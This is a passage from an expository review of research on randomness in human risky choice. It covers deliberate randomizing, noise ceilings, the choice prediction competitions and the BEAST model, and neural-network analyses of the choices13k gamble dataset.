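A third possibility is that she compares the options perfectly but her preferences fluctuate. She may be bolder on some days than on others, and her probability of choosing a gamble is the probability that she is in a mood that favors it. Amos Tversky took roughly this view in 1969, in a passage that Regenwetter and Dana quote, and concluded that "preference should be defined in a probabilistic fashion." Someone whose ranking changes between choices can pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and so appear to have circular preferences even though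 she had an ordinary ranking each time. Regenwetter and Dana found that the data from many experiments designed to produce circular choices are consistent with this explanation.

The noise may instead come from how the brain represents the amounts at stake. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford have argued that it represents money imprecisely, much as it does brightness or weight, with errors that grow in proportion to the amount. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten should then leave the reversal rate about the same. Most choices also involve several attributes, such as an apartment's price, size and commute. Mezzadri and Woodford examine where the imprecision arises when people combine them in *Sources of Imprecision in Integrated Value Comparisons*.

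Finally, people may change their answers on purpose. Suppose someone is unsure how to judge two gambles. One way of judging values the first at $10 and the second at $4, and another way reverses those values. If she goes by the worst case, each gamble is worth $4 to her, but a coin flip between them is worth more than $4 by either way of judging. Giving different answers to the same question is one way to get that coin flip.

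| Source of noise | Chooses a plainly worse option | Switches when a question comes three times in a row | Pays for a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | As often as any other error | Yes | Only by accident |
| Noisy comparison | Sometimes | No | Possibly |
| Fluctuating preferences | Never | No | Never |
| Imprecise numbers | If the numbers are close | Only if she reads them afresh | No |
| Deliberate randomizing | Never | Yes | Possibly |

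In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; final version 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva designed an experiment around the last two columns. They asked 80 students ten questions about gambles on a four-sided die and paid them for one randomly selected round. In three questions, one gamble was at least as good as the other whatever the die showed. In another three, one was clearly better, though not on every roll. The other four were hard. In one of these, the first gamble paid 38 tokens, worth five cents each, on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two.

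The students first saw each question several times, far apart and without warning. On each hard question, between 39% and 51% of them gave at least one different answer in three tries, which works out to a reversal rate of 26% to 34%. On each of the other questions, at most 6% gave a different answer. Slips at a fixed rate can't explain this difference, and the size of the gap in value between the options doesn't explain it well either. Hardly anyone switched on one of the other questions, where the gambles' expected values differed by only half a token, while those in the hard question above differed by more than seven. Noisy comparison might still explain the pattern if similar options are easier to compare, and some models do let the noise depend on how much the options differ.

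The pattern lies between the two cases used for the ceiling. Nearly all the easy answers were certain, but not everyone answered the hard questions by a fair coin flip. If they had, about 75% of students would have given at least one different answer in three tries. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox had considered the possibility that people answer every question either with certainty or by a fair coin flip, but set it aside because he knew of no theory that would lead to it. Deliberate randomizing on hard questions would produce something fairly close to it.

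Agranov and Ortoleva then told the students that questions would be repeated, and asked seven of the questions three times in a row. Even so, 71% of the students changed at least one answer. Some 61% switched in both this part and the earlier one but never when one gamble was plainly worse, a pattern that fits only deliberate randomizing. Another 23% switched only when the repeats were far apart. Most of those who switched when the repeats were back to back later said they had done so on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify. When the researchers asked a new group one of the hard questions with stakes ten times higher, half switched, about the same share as before, so carelessness over small sums is unlikely to explain the switching.

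Agranov and Ortoleva point out that their test assumes moods don't change while someone answers the same question three times. If preferences can change within seconds, fluctuation explains the switching as well. Announcing the repeats might also have prompted some students to vary their answers. It is harder to explain the coin flip in these ways. In one round per question, students could pay a token to have a computer choose between the gambles at random, and 29% did so at least once, nearly always on hard questions. This is good evidence that a minority of people randomize deliberately. In a later experiment, reported in *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), people could randomize at every step as one option gradually improved. Most people did so in most of the questions, and over a wide range of values.

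How much a model can predict depends on why people's choices are noisy. If people randomize on purpose, a short rule may predict when they will do it but can't predict which option they will pick each time. Someone inferring values from choices would discount slips as errors but treat deliberate randomizing as part of what the person wants.

The choice of noise model also affects how well a theory predicts. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five such models and concluded that choosing among them may matter far more for prediction than choosing between expected utility and rival theories. Orme and Hey had found that expected utility plus noise did as well as any other theory for almost 40% of their subjects.

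### Is noise only structure that nobody has found?

Psychologists can test how much of a simple model's apparent noise is actually predictable by giving the same data to a far more flexible model. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did this with records of 1,392 people playing 169,376 short gambling games.

In each game, the player chooses between two slot machines with different average payouts. The first four plays are fixed in advance, so that everyone has the same amount of information about each machine. The player then makes either one free choice or six. With six, trying the machine that looks worse can increase her total winnings, because she can use what she learns. People explore more in the longer games. Their first free choice also follows the observed payouts less closely, which psychologists call random exploration. This happens even when they have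 seen both machines equally often and so would learn no more from one than from the other.

The standard model of the game has three constants, for the appeal of the less familiar machine, a bias toward the left or right, and noise. Luo and colleagues compared it with seven neural networks on games that none of the models had seen. They measured fit by McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (bits needed with the model / bits needed with a constant guess)

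The simple model scored 0.22 and the networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39. A constant guess needs almost exactly one bit per choice here, so the simple model saves about 217 bits per 1,000 choices and the best network saves about 385. Simple models had therefore missed a good deal of structure, which looked like noise.

Much of that structure seems to come from differences between people. Without information about who was playing, the networks were right 81.1% of the time in short games and 73.1% in long ones, compared with 80.7% and 73.2% for a single simple model for everyone. With that information, the networks reached 81.9% and 75.9%, about two points better than simple models fitted to each person. Even a small network with just two memory units scored 0.31, achieving more than half of the improvement from the simple model to the best network.

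Over all the games, the best network would save about 28,500 bits more than the simple model, before counting the bits needed to describe the network.

If the extra variability in long games were hidden structure, the flexible networks should have improved predictions most for those games and narrowed the gap with short games. The gap was 8.0 points for networks without information about the player and 6.0 points for those with it. Adding information from earlier games reduced it to 5.4 points, but only because predictions for short games got worse. The gap was already there in people's first game, before they had time to develop habits. It also shrank over the six free choices of a long game, as exploring became less useful.

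The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. Luo and colleagues conclude that the remaining variability is consistent with a random component, but acknowledge that the gap alone doesn't prove there is one. They had no record of where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting, or how alert or bored they were. Any of these might have determined choices that the networks couldn't predict. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that the amount of variability follows a rule. People become less predictable when exploring is more useful, and a short formula can describe this pattern even if no model can predict the individual choices.

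### A floor that depends on the inputs

As the Zurich valuations showed, what counts as noise depends on what the researchers recorded. In information theory, if Y is the choice, X the problem and Z some further measurement, then

H(Y | X, Z) ≤ H(Y | X)

where H is the average number of bits that the best possible model needs. An extra input can lower the floor or leave it where it is, but it can't raise it.

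Past choices are the most obvious input to add. Suppose that half of all people always take a certain gamble and the other half never do. A model that sees only the problem will be right half the time, but one that also sees an earlier answer from each person will always be right. The gain is smaller when people are less consistent. A model that copies someone's last answer to the same problem is right whenever she doesn't switch, or 75% of the time if the reversal rate is 25%. If she picks her preferred option 85% of the time on every problem, using the majority of three earlier answers raises the model's accuracy to 81%. If she is certain on half the problems and flips a coin on the rest, one earlier answer is enough to reach the highest accuracy possible.

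Response times can also help by showing which choices people are likely to repeat. Under the drift diffusion model, a slow answer suggests that the options were nearly tied. Suppose half of people's answers are quick and half are slow, and they repeat 95% of the quick ones and 55% of the slow ones. Predicting that they will repeat their last answer is right 75% of the time, whether or not the model knows the response times. But a model that knows them can assign a 95% chance of repetition to quick answers and 55% to slow ones, which reduces the information needed to encode 1,000 repeated choices from 811 bits to about 640. A response time is known only once the choice is made, so it can only help to predict later choices. Ma and Peters (2020) argue in *A neural network walks into a lab* that researchers have made too little use of response times, and of how behavior changes with learning,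 when judging whether a neural network behaves like a person.

For these reasons, any estimate of the noise ceiling is provisional. Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, has already exceeded one such estimate. Experiments can show that some apparent noise was structure, but they can't show that the rest is pure chance, because a variable nobody has recorded yet might predict some of it.

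A model can fall far short of the ceiling even if its theory is correct, because researchers have to estimate its constants from noisy choices. Wilcox simulated people whose choices followed a known theory exactly, apart from noise. He fitted that same theory to 100 choices from each simulated person and used it to predict how often each would take the safer gamble in 50 new problems. The true probabilities would have explained 60% to 70% of the differences between people, but the estimated ones typically explained barely 10%. Counting how often each person had taken the safer gamble in the first 100 choices gave better predictions than the fitted theory.

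## What did the choice prediction competitions find?

Researchers who test a theory usually choose the problems, the rival theories and the fitting method themselves. In a choice prediction competition, no single team makes most of these decisions. The organizers run an experiment, publish the results with some baseline models, and invite anyone to submit a model as a computer program. They pick the winner using a second experiment, with new problems from the same pool. Entrants see its results only after the deadline, so nobody can tune a model to them.

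A complaint by the economist Alvin Roth partly motivated the competitions. He said that behavioral theories rarely make clear when they apply, so anyone who publishes one should print a toll-free number and be ready to answer questions. If a theory is written as a program that predicts a choice rate for any problem, people can apply it without asking its author.

### The 2010 competition

In *A Choice Prediction Competition* (2010), Erev, Ert and colleagues reported three contests to predict how people choose between a sure sum and a gamble with two possible payoffs. In the description contest, students read the payoffs and probabilities and chose once. In the sampling contest, they drew cards from two unlabeled decks for as long as they liked and then made one real choice. In the repeated contest, they pressed one of two unmarked buttons 100 times and saw what each press earned. Each contest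 had 60 published problems and 60 test problems, and researchers entered 23 models in all.

On the described gambles, the organizers' own baseline, a version of prospect theory with noisy choices, was worth 81 equivalent observations, more than the 56 for the winning entry, a logistic regression. Without the noise, prospect theory was worth only about two, because it predicts that everybody will choose the same option. Thirty-two Harvard students played the test problems for money and then guessed how others had chosen. The typical student's guesses were worth 1.9 observations, no better than prospect theory without noise.

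We can also estimate completeness from the published choice rates. A constant guess of 50% would have had a mean squared error of about 0.095 on the test problems. Noisy prospect theory had an error of 0.0102, of which about 0.0082 was sampling noise, because only 20 students answered each problem. It was therefore about 98% complete, though the figure is this high partly because a constant guess of 50% is easy to beat.

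The same formula failed when people learned about the options from experience, though a different short rule described those choices. The formula was worth 2.3 observations in the sampling contest and 2.2 in the repeated one, less than a constant guess of 50% was worth. One problem offered a choice between a sure loss of 6.4 shekels and a gamble with a 2% chance of winning 7.4 and a 98% chance of losing 6.6. Among students who read the odds, 90% took the gamble, compared with 10% of those who learned by drawing cards. The second group drew about nine cards on average from the two decks together, so most of them had probably never seen the win. People tend to act as if a rare event were more likely than it is when they read about it, and less likely than it is when they learn from experience.

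### Fourteen anomalies in one space

The 2015 competition tested whether a single model could cover both. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017) collected 14 well-known departures from maximizing expected value and built a space of problems that contained them all. The space has 11 dimensions, which cover the payoffs and probabilities, the number and spread of the outcomes, whether the two options' payoffs are correlated, whether one option's probabilities are hidden, and whether people see the results of their choices. The organizers published results for 30 problems picked to show the anomalies and 60 drawn at random. Another 60 random problems formed the test.

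Each student chose 25 times in each problem. For the first five choices they had only the description. After that, they saw what both options had paid each time. All 14 anomalies appeared, but most were weaker than in the original studies, and feedback removed or reversed most of those that occur when people choose from descriptions alone. For example, before feedback, students chose an 80% chance of 4 shekels over a sure 3 shekels 42% of the time. When the organizers divided both chances by four, students chose the 20% chance of 4 shekels over the 25% chance of 3 shekels 61% of the time. Under expected utility theory, that change should not affect which option a person prefers. With feedback, the two rates were 60% and 62%.

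Researchers submitted 25 models. Fourteen resembled the organizers' baseline, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). Three were versions of prospect theory with different constants for different situations, and seven relied mainly on statistical methods such as machine learning. Models of the BEAST type took the top 12 places. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winner made a small addition to BEAST and used no machine learning. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016), an entrant's account of a model that combined machine learning with behavioral features, reports that the model came 14th, behind 13 variants of BEAST and ahead of every other type of entry.

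Ninety problems are few for training a machine learning method that has no built-in assumptions about how people choose. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the 2015 data alone in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, and the networks fitted the noise and failed on every other dataset.

### How BEAST makes a choice

BEAST simulates a person who works out the expected value of each option, imagines a few possible outcomes, and adds the two together with some noise. She takes option A if

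(EV_A − EV_B) + (S_A − S_B) + e > 0

Here EV is an option's expected value, S is the average of the payoffs she imagines for it, and e is a random error. If one option is plainly better than the other, the error is zero. If the probabilities are hidden, she replaces the expected value with a somewhat pessimistic guess and corrects it as she gets feedback.

She imagines one to three outcomes and uses one of four sampling tools for each. The table shows what each tool gives in a problem from the 2015 experiment, a choice between a sure 30 shekels and a gamble with equal chances of winning 50 or losing 1.

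| Tool | What she imagines | Sure 30 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | A payoff drawn at the stated odds | 30 | 50 or −1 |
| Equal weighting | A payoff drawn as if all were equally likely | 30 | 50 or −1 |
| Pessimism | The worst payoff | 30 | −1 |
| Sign | Only whether she gains or loses | 51 | 51 or −51 |

The sign tool replaces every gain with the full range of payoffs in the problem, here 51, and every loss with minus that range. The pessimism tool works only if some payoff is positive and the two worst payoffs are not too similar. Otherwise it gives the same draws as equal weighting.

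The sure 30 has the higher expected value, by 30 − 24.5 = 5.5. Suppose she imagines three outcomes for the gamble, 50 twice from the unbiased tool and −1 from the pessimism tool. Their average is (50 + 50 − 1)/3 = 33, which favors the gamble by 3. If the error is −2, the total is 5.5 − 3 − 2 = 0.5, and she takes the sure 30. With an error of −3, she would have gambled. If her third sample had also been 50, the samples would have favored the gamble by 20, far more than the 5.5 difference in expected value. Her choices are noisy largely because she imagines so few outcomes.

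The chance that she uses one of the three biased tools falls as she gains experience:

P(biased) = β / (β + 1 + t^θ)

where t is the number of choices with feedback so far, and β and θ are constants that vary between people. If β is 2 and θ is 0.5, the chance falls from 67% before any feedback to 27% after 19 rounds of it. From then on, the unbiased tool replays outcomes she has actually seen. An option that usually pays more will usually look better in a small sample, even if a rare disaster makes it worse on average, so BEAST predicts that people with experience will neglect rare events.

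The tools also produce the shift between the two problems with 3 and 4 shekels. When the 3 is certain, pessimism favors it because its worst payoff is 3 rather than 0, and equal weighting favors it because its average is 3 rather than 2. When both options are long shots, the worst payoff is 0 either way, so pessimism switches to equal weighting. This favors the chance of 4, which has an average of 2 rather than 1.5.

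BEAST predicts a choice rate by simulating many such people and counting how many choose each option. Six fitted numbers set the ranges from which it draws their traits, and only four of the six matter for described gambles without feedback. But the model's full description is longer than six numbers, because the tools and their conditions take about five manuscript pages to define. Erev and colleagues admit that the model is "not elegant" and that they added some of its assumptions after seeing the data, which is why it mattered to test the model on unseen problems.

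### The 2018 competition

The next competition, described in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019), allowed both options to have up to ten outcomes. The training data consisted of the 150 problems from 2015 and 60 new ones, and the test used another 60. The training and test data together contain 694,500 choices by 926 people. Entrants had to predict the average choice rate in each of five blocks of five choices, the first without feedback and the other four with it. Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted a model. Those who answered a survey afterwards reported spending an average of 66 hours on their model.

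A model's avoidable error, meaning its error above the lowest possible error, is inversely proportional to its equivalent observations. An entry with twice as many equivalent observations as another therefore has half as much avoidable error.

| Entry | Rank | Equivalent observations | Avoidable error (winner = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST's prediction and theory-based features, with gradient boosting | 1 | 23.7 | 1.00 |
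| Best model without machine learning | 2 | 22.7 | 1.04 |
| Only model without behavioral theory | 16 | 15.2 | 1.56 |

Gradient boosting is a machine learning method that builds small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. The winning team gave it the numbers that define each problem, BEAST's own prediction, and features based on BEAST's mechanisms, such as how often one option pays more than the other. When Plonsky and colleagues later removed either BEAST's prediction or the features based on its mechanisms, the model's predictions got worse. The second-place entry was also based heavily on BEAST. All seven entries that combined machine learning with theory used the predictions of BEAST or a close variant.

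These scores come from the 2019 manuscript. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) call the winning model BEAST-GB in the journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, and report that it also does well on larger datasets. In a separate track of the competition, entrants predicted the choices of particular individuals, and no entry did better than predicting that each person would choose as the average person does.

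### How short a rule was enough?

The second-placed model, which used no machine learning, had only 4% more avoidable error than the winner. The winner's predictions correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's, so its machine learning mostly made small corrections to a psychological model. Those corrections used 978 trees with up to seven splits each, which would take tens of thousands of bits to describe. By a rough calculation, the winner's greater accuracy than the second-placed model would save less than a thousand bits across all the choices in the dataset. The second-placed model therefore has a much shorter total description length, counting both the model and the choices.

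Plonsky and colleagues resampled the test problems and found that 14 entries did not predict significantly worse than the winner. This is partly because the entries had much in common, and partly because the test had only 60 problems, too few to tell whether the winner or the runner-up was really better. The test was still large enough to show that the entry without behavioral theory was worse than the winner.

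Although BEAST was level with the winner and beat nearly every other model that people could build from a small dataset, it wasn't close to the noise ceiling. Bourgin and colleagues, whose team had won in 2018, later trained a neural network on many choices simulated by BEAST and then on the real data. Its mean squared error on the 2018 test problems was 0.0048, against 0.0070 for the competition's BEAST baseline. Thomas and colleagues trained a network in the same way for the 2015 problems, and its error on the test set was 0.0053, against 0.0098 for BEAST. At least 46% of BEAST's error on those problems therefore came from structure that it had missed. This gap is too large to dismiss, even though the test results were public by then, which made the task easier than winning a competition.

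Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, looked for a different kind of compression in the same data. He listed eight rules that each fit in a sentence, such as taking the option with the better worst case or the better most likely payoff. For each person, he matched every choice with a rule that recommends it and concentrated the matches on as few rules as possible. Two of the rules pick the left or the right option, so together they can account for any choice, and the measure of concentration can only range from about 0.52 to 1. The average in the 2018 data was 0.545. About 53% of people had significantly more concentrated choices than BEAST produces for the same problems, so people may follow simple rules more consistently than BEAST's simulated people do.

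The signal is weak, though. The average excess over the floor was 0.028 in the 2018 data and 0.006 in the 2015 data. When Seror also allowed for which problems each person faced, the share of people whose choices were more concentrated than prospect theory predicts fell from 62% to 23%.

### Did the competitions favor BEAST?

The organizers of the 2015 competition also invented BEAST, designed the problem space and chose the scoring. Four of the five blocks came with feedback, so 80% of the score depended on choices that prospect theory was never meant to cover. Entrants in 2015 also had to show that their models reproduced all 14 anomalies, which prospect theory can hardly do with one set of constants.

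Plonsky and colleagues addressed the complaint about feedback by comparing BEAST with older theories on the first block alone, leaving out problems with hidden probabilities. They fitted the older theories to 182 of the remaining problems and tested them on 48 others. BEAST kept its constants from the full data, which included choices with feedback. They also used each theory's prediction as an input to a random forest, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees.

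| Theory | Mean squared error | Equivalent observations | With a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory with noise | 0.0198 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.6 | 3.7 |

In decision by sampling, people count how many simple comparisons each option wins. In the priority heuristic, they compare the worst payoffs first and look further only if those are close. BEAST had less than half the avoidable error of its closest competitor, so feedback can't fully explain its lead.

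In the 2015 experiments, unlike in ordinary one-shot choices, people made each choice five times in a row and had often seen feedback on earlier problems. The experiments included checks on whether either difference affected the results. In one, 60 people faced each of the 30 anomaly problems only once, without feedback, and chose in much the same way. In another, some students made all their no-feedback choices before seeing any feedback. Their choice rates correlated at 0.92 or more with those of students who took the problems one at a time.

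The objection about the space of problems is stronger. In 2010, when every problem was a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with two payoffs, noisy prospect theory's error was only about 0.002 above sampling noise. On the wider range of problems in 2018, its error was about 0.019 above sampling noise, and BEAST's was about 0.009 above. A short formula can be nearly complete on a narrow set of problems and poor outside it, as the restrictiveness results for gambles with more payoffs suggest. Nobody entered BEAST in the 2010 contest, so we can't tell from the competitions which model is better on that narrower set.

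The 2018 comparison also used a weaker version of prospect theory. The 2010 version divided the difference in value between the options by how far apart their payoffs were, so it predicted more random choices when payoffs were spread out. Erev and colleagues suspected at the time that this scaling helped it beat the logistic regression. The 2018 version left it out, so a given difference in value had the same effect however spread out the payoffs were. People do choose more randomly as payoffs spread out. In the 2015 data, before feedback, they took a sure 3 over a sure 2 in 97% of choices, but took a sure 18 over an even chance of 64 or −33 in only 68%, although the sure option's advantage in average payoff was larger (2.5 rather than 1). BEAST produces this pattern because it relies on small samples. Some of its lead may therefore come from a better account of noise, which would fit Wilcox's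 warning that the choice of noise model can matter more than the choice of theory.

Feedback may make choices easier to predict in general. In the abstract of a seminar talk, Plonsky described first choices as idiosyncratic and repeated choices with feedback as more stable. If so, the competition scores overstate how well every model would predict decisions that people make only once, such as choosing a pension.

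### What can a competition expose?

Citations of the original prospect theory papers kept rising through 2025 despite the theory's losses in the competitions. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) argue in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* that peer review can keep researchers relying on assumptions they no longer question, and that open competitions can draw attention back to those assumptions.

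They illustrate the argument with a game. Each researcher chooses between a safe approach that pays 7 or 1 and a risky one that pays 20 or 0. The chance of the higher payoff is one half if the choice matches those of two colleagues who act as reviewers, and zero otherwise. If everyone plays safe, each earns 4 on average, and anyone who switches alone earns nothing. The group can therefore stay with the safe approach, although everyone would earn 10 on average if they all took the risk. In the competition version, the payoff is the accuracy of the researcher's model, and only the researchers with the most accurate models get paid. Anyone who plays safe then loses to anyone whose risky approach succeeds, so everyone takes the risk.

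The game shows how a field could get stuck, but this result depends on payoffs that make the unconventional approach better on average. Erev and his coauthors acknowledge that many risky research programs lead nowhere. The evidence that this field was stuck has to come from the competitions. Erev and his coauthors blame the assumptions that people believe the odds they read and judge each option in isolation. They think BEAST won because people doubt descriptions and use them as cues to recall similar past choices.

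The scores support only part of this explanation. Before feedback, BEAST calculates expected values from the stated odds, as someone who trusted those odds would, and its unbiased tool draws from the same odds. Its equations would therefore make the same predictions even if the account of doubt and memory were wrong. The scores better support the claim that people don't judge options in isolation, because BEAST's formula compares the options. Whether the pessimism tool applies to a gamble depends on the worst payoff of the alternative.

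Competitions can also encourage entrants to build similar models. In 2010, the organizers published strong baselines partly to discourage entries that were unlikely to win. In 2015, more than half of the entrants stayed close to the published baseline, and in 2018 every team that combined theory with machine learning built on it. This was sensible with a few hundred problems to learn from, since the one team that used no behavioral theory came 16th. Theory could matter less with thousands of problems, because a flexible model could then learn from the data much of what BEAST's designers had to supply by hand.

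## What did neural networks find in 13,000 choice problems?

The 2018 competition gave entrants only 210 problems to learn from, too few to show whether a flexible model could do without theory. To find out, Joshua Peterson, David Bourgin and colleagues built a larger dataset of choice problems, choices13k, which they first described in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. They randomly generated about 100,000 problems from the space of the 2015 competition and gave a random sample of 13,006 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

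According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can simulate human behavior, 14,711 American workers took part. Each worker faced 20 problems, 16 with feedback and four without, and made five choices on each. The researchers excluded anyone who picked the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time. On average, 16 people answered each problem.

One problem offered a choice between two gambling machines. Machine A paid $26 with 95% probability and lost $1 otherwise. Machine B paid $21 with 95% probability and $23 otherwise. Machine A has the higher expected value, $24.65 against $21.10, but only Machine B rules out a loss.

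The workers earned 75 cents plus a bonus of 10% of one randomly selected reward. If that reward was negative, the bonus was zero, so a loss of $50 cost a worker no more than a loss of $1. Any aversion to losses in the data therefore comes from how people felt about the numbers on the screen.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analyzed 9,831 of the problems, leaving out those that hid one option's probabilities and those without feedback. Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, points out that problems with feedback had more answers each, which made their choice rates more precise. But because every problem analyzed had feedback, people made four of their five choices on each one after seeing what both options had paid.

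### A ladder of assumptions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. With enough data it can approximate almost any pattern, but people can rarely work out the pattern from the weights. Peterson and colleagues therefore kept part of a theory's formula fixed and let a network learn the rest. They then relaxed the formula one assumption at a time, and the drop in error at each step showed how much error that assumption had caused.

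The first three models give each gamble a value V and turn the two values into a choice rate:

P(A) = e^(ηV(A)) / (e^(ηV(A)) + e^(ηV(B)))

Here η controls how consistently people take the gamble with the higher value. The models differ in how they compute V from a gamble's payoffs x and probabilities p:

- **Learned expected utility:** V = Σ u(x)p. The network learns the utility curve u and has to use the stated probabilities.
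- **Learned prospect theory:** V = Σ u(x)π(p). The network also learns the weighting curve π.
- **Free valuation:** V = f(x, p). The network can combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but Machine A has to get the same value whatever the alternative is.
- **Unconstrained network:** P(A) = g(x_A, p_A, x_B, p_B). The network takes both gambles as input and doesn't need to give either a value of its own.

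The table gives Peterson and colleagues' figures for how often each model picks the option most people chose, in problems it was not trained on. The mean squared errors come from Seror, who refitted all the models. The last column is the mean squared error minus the lowest possible error, which is about 0.007, judging from the completeness scores Plonsky and colleagues give for the same problems.

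| Model | Picks the majority's choice | Mean squared error | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned expected utility | 81.4% | 0.0222 | 0.015 |
| Learned prospect theory | 82.3% | 0.0206 | 0.014 |
| Free valuation | – | 0.0192 | 0.012 |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% | 0.0134 | 0.006 |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% | 0.0114 | 0.004 |

The percentages make the models look more alike than they are. In many problems people split almost evenly, so chance decides which option gets the majority. If 55% of all people would take a gamble, most people in a random sample of 16 will still refuse it about a quarter of the time, and no model can predict when that will happen. Squared error also measures how close a prediction is to the actual split, so when the true share is 55%, predicting 55% scores better than predicting 80%. On that measure, the unconstrained network has less than half the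 avoidable error of learned prospect theory.

### The curves that economists had already drawn

The learned utility curve flattens as payoffs grow and treats gains and losses differently, much as economists had proposed. With a quarter of the data, it predicted choices better than any utility formula researchers had written by hand. The learned probability-weighting curve outperformed the handwritten versions with a fifth of the data. It overweights low and medium probabilities, but much less than the curves used in most applications of prospect theory.

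Peterson and colleagues attribute the weaker overweighting of rare events partly to their wider range of problems. Feedback probably contributed too, since the 2015 competition showed that it removes or reverses this overweighting.

These curves can be written down without a network. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used an automated search to find short formulas that predict the choices in this dataset. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, and its version of prospect theory predicted the majority's choice 82.4% of the time, as often as the learned curves did. On the paper's measure of complexity, expected utility scored 14, prospect theory 30, and the best formula 38. The best formula used power curves for both payoffs and probabilities, and added a function that keeps only the amount by which one gamble beats the other.

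The large dataset also reversed an older ranking. In cumulative prospect theory, the weight on a payoff depends on its rank among the gamble's payoffs. Peterson and colleagues found that this theory predicted choices better than the simpler version of prospect theory when both were trained on a few hundred problems, but worse when they were trained on thousands. The cumulative version can't predict that people will prefer a gamble that is plainly worse than its alternative, while the simpler one can. This restriction is sensible for a theory of careful choice and helps when data are scarce, but with more data it makes predictions worse if people sometimes do take the worse gamble.

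### What changes when the model has both gambles

In the original study, free valuation improved on learned prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. In Seror's refit, the two improvements were nearly equal. Letting the network use both gambles at once helped much more, cutting the error by about 0.006 in the refit, four times as much as either earlier improvement.

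This result rules out a large family of short rules. If each gamble has a value that doesn't depend on the alternative, and the formula above turns values into choice rates, the odds must multiply. Suppose 75% of people choose A over B and 75% choose B over C, so the odds are three to one in each case. The odds of choosing A over C must then be nine to one, or 90%. This holds for any utility curve, weighting curve or other method that values gambles separately. A model that evaluates the two gambles together can predict 70% instead, or even that most people choose C over A.

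*To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021), a comment on the study, concluded that the main problem with popular models such as prospect theory is that they assume people evaluate each option in isolation. But the size of the unconstrained network's gain doesn't show that an option's value changes with the alternative. The first three models also use the same η for every problem, so some of the gain may come from learning that people choose more randomly when payoffs are spread out.

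Peterson and colleagues looked for the kind of context that mattered by going back to a formula like that of prospect theory and letting its curves depend on other features of the problem:

V(A) = Σ u(x, c₁)π(p, c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ stand for whatever else the curves may depend on. Predictions hardly improved when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but they improved markedly when it could also depend on the payoffs in the competing gamble. Letting the weighting curve depend on the probabilities in both gambles helped only slightly. People's choices were therefore still close to those predicted by a weighted sum of utilities, but with curves that shift with the payoffs on offer.

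Existing theories that include context had not captured this pattern. The researchers tested 21 other well-known theories, several of which let one option influence the value of another, and none predicted choices better than prospect theory.

### Two utility curves and two weighting curves

To find a simpler version of the pattern, the researchers looked for the problems where the unconstrained network's predictions differed most from those of the classic theories. Two kinds of problem stood out: those where every payoff of one gamble was better than every payoff of the other, and those where people had to choose between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble.

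The model they built from this, the mixture of theories, contains two utility curves and two weighting curves, and blends each pair to suit the problem:

u(x) = a·u₁(x) + (1 − a)·u₂(x)

π(p) = b·π₁(p) + (1 − b)·π₂(p)

Two small neural networks take both gambles as input and set a and b, which lie between 0 and 1. If one gamble is worse in every outcome, the model doesn't use the curves and instead predicts a fixed choice rate. That rate accounts for some people choosing the worse gamble, perhaps because some online workers weren't paying attention.

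The model learned the shapes of its curves without having them set in advance, and they are familiar. One utility curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One weighting curve is a straight line, which leaves probabilities as stated, and the other overweights small probabilities. If a and b are both 1, the model is ordinary expected utility with a symmetric utility curve. If both are 0, it is close to classic prospect theory. The same possible loss of $1 from Machine A can count for more or less depending on what Machine B offers.

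A problem's highest payoff, its lowest payoff and how much its payoffs varied best predicted which utility curve the model used. The lowest payoff and the number of losses best predicted which weighting curve it used. A version whose mixing networks received only the payoffs predicted about as well as the one that also received the probabilities.

The mixture correctly predicts the majority's choice 84.2% of the time, which closes nearly three-quarters of the 2.5-percentage-point gap between learned prospect theory and the unconstrained network. Its squared error is at least as low as the network's, and it reaches that level with less data. The apparently complicated dependence on context is therefore mostly a switch between theories that economists already had.

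The model also predicts individuals' choices somewhat better than the best handwritten version of prospect theory. The researchers took the mixture they had trained on everyone's choices, adjusted it to some of each person's choices, and predicted the rest. The average squared error was 0.058, which is 8% lower than the 0.063 for prospect theory under the same procedure. Both errors are several times larger than those for choice rates, as one would expect for individual choices. Without a noise ceiling for individuals, we can't tell how much of the model's error a better model could remove.

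### How compact is the mixture?

The four curves are short to describe, but the mixture also needs the two networks that set a and b. These networks may contain something like a one-sentence rule, such as "overweight losses when the stakes are high", along with many small adjustments that no sentence would capture. In Seror's refit, 40 numbers describe each pair of gambles. A mixing network with 40 inputs and only ten hidden units would have more than 400 weights.

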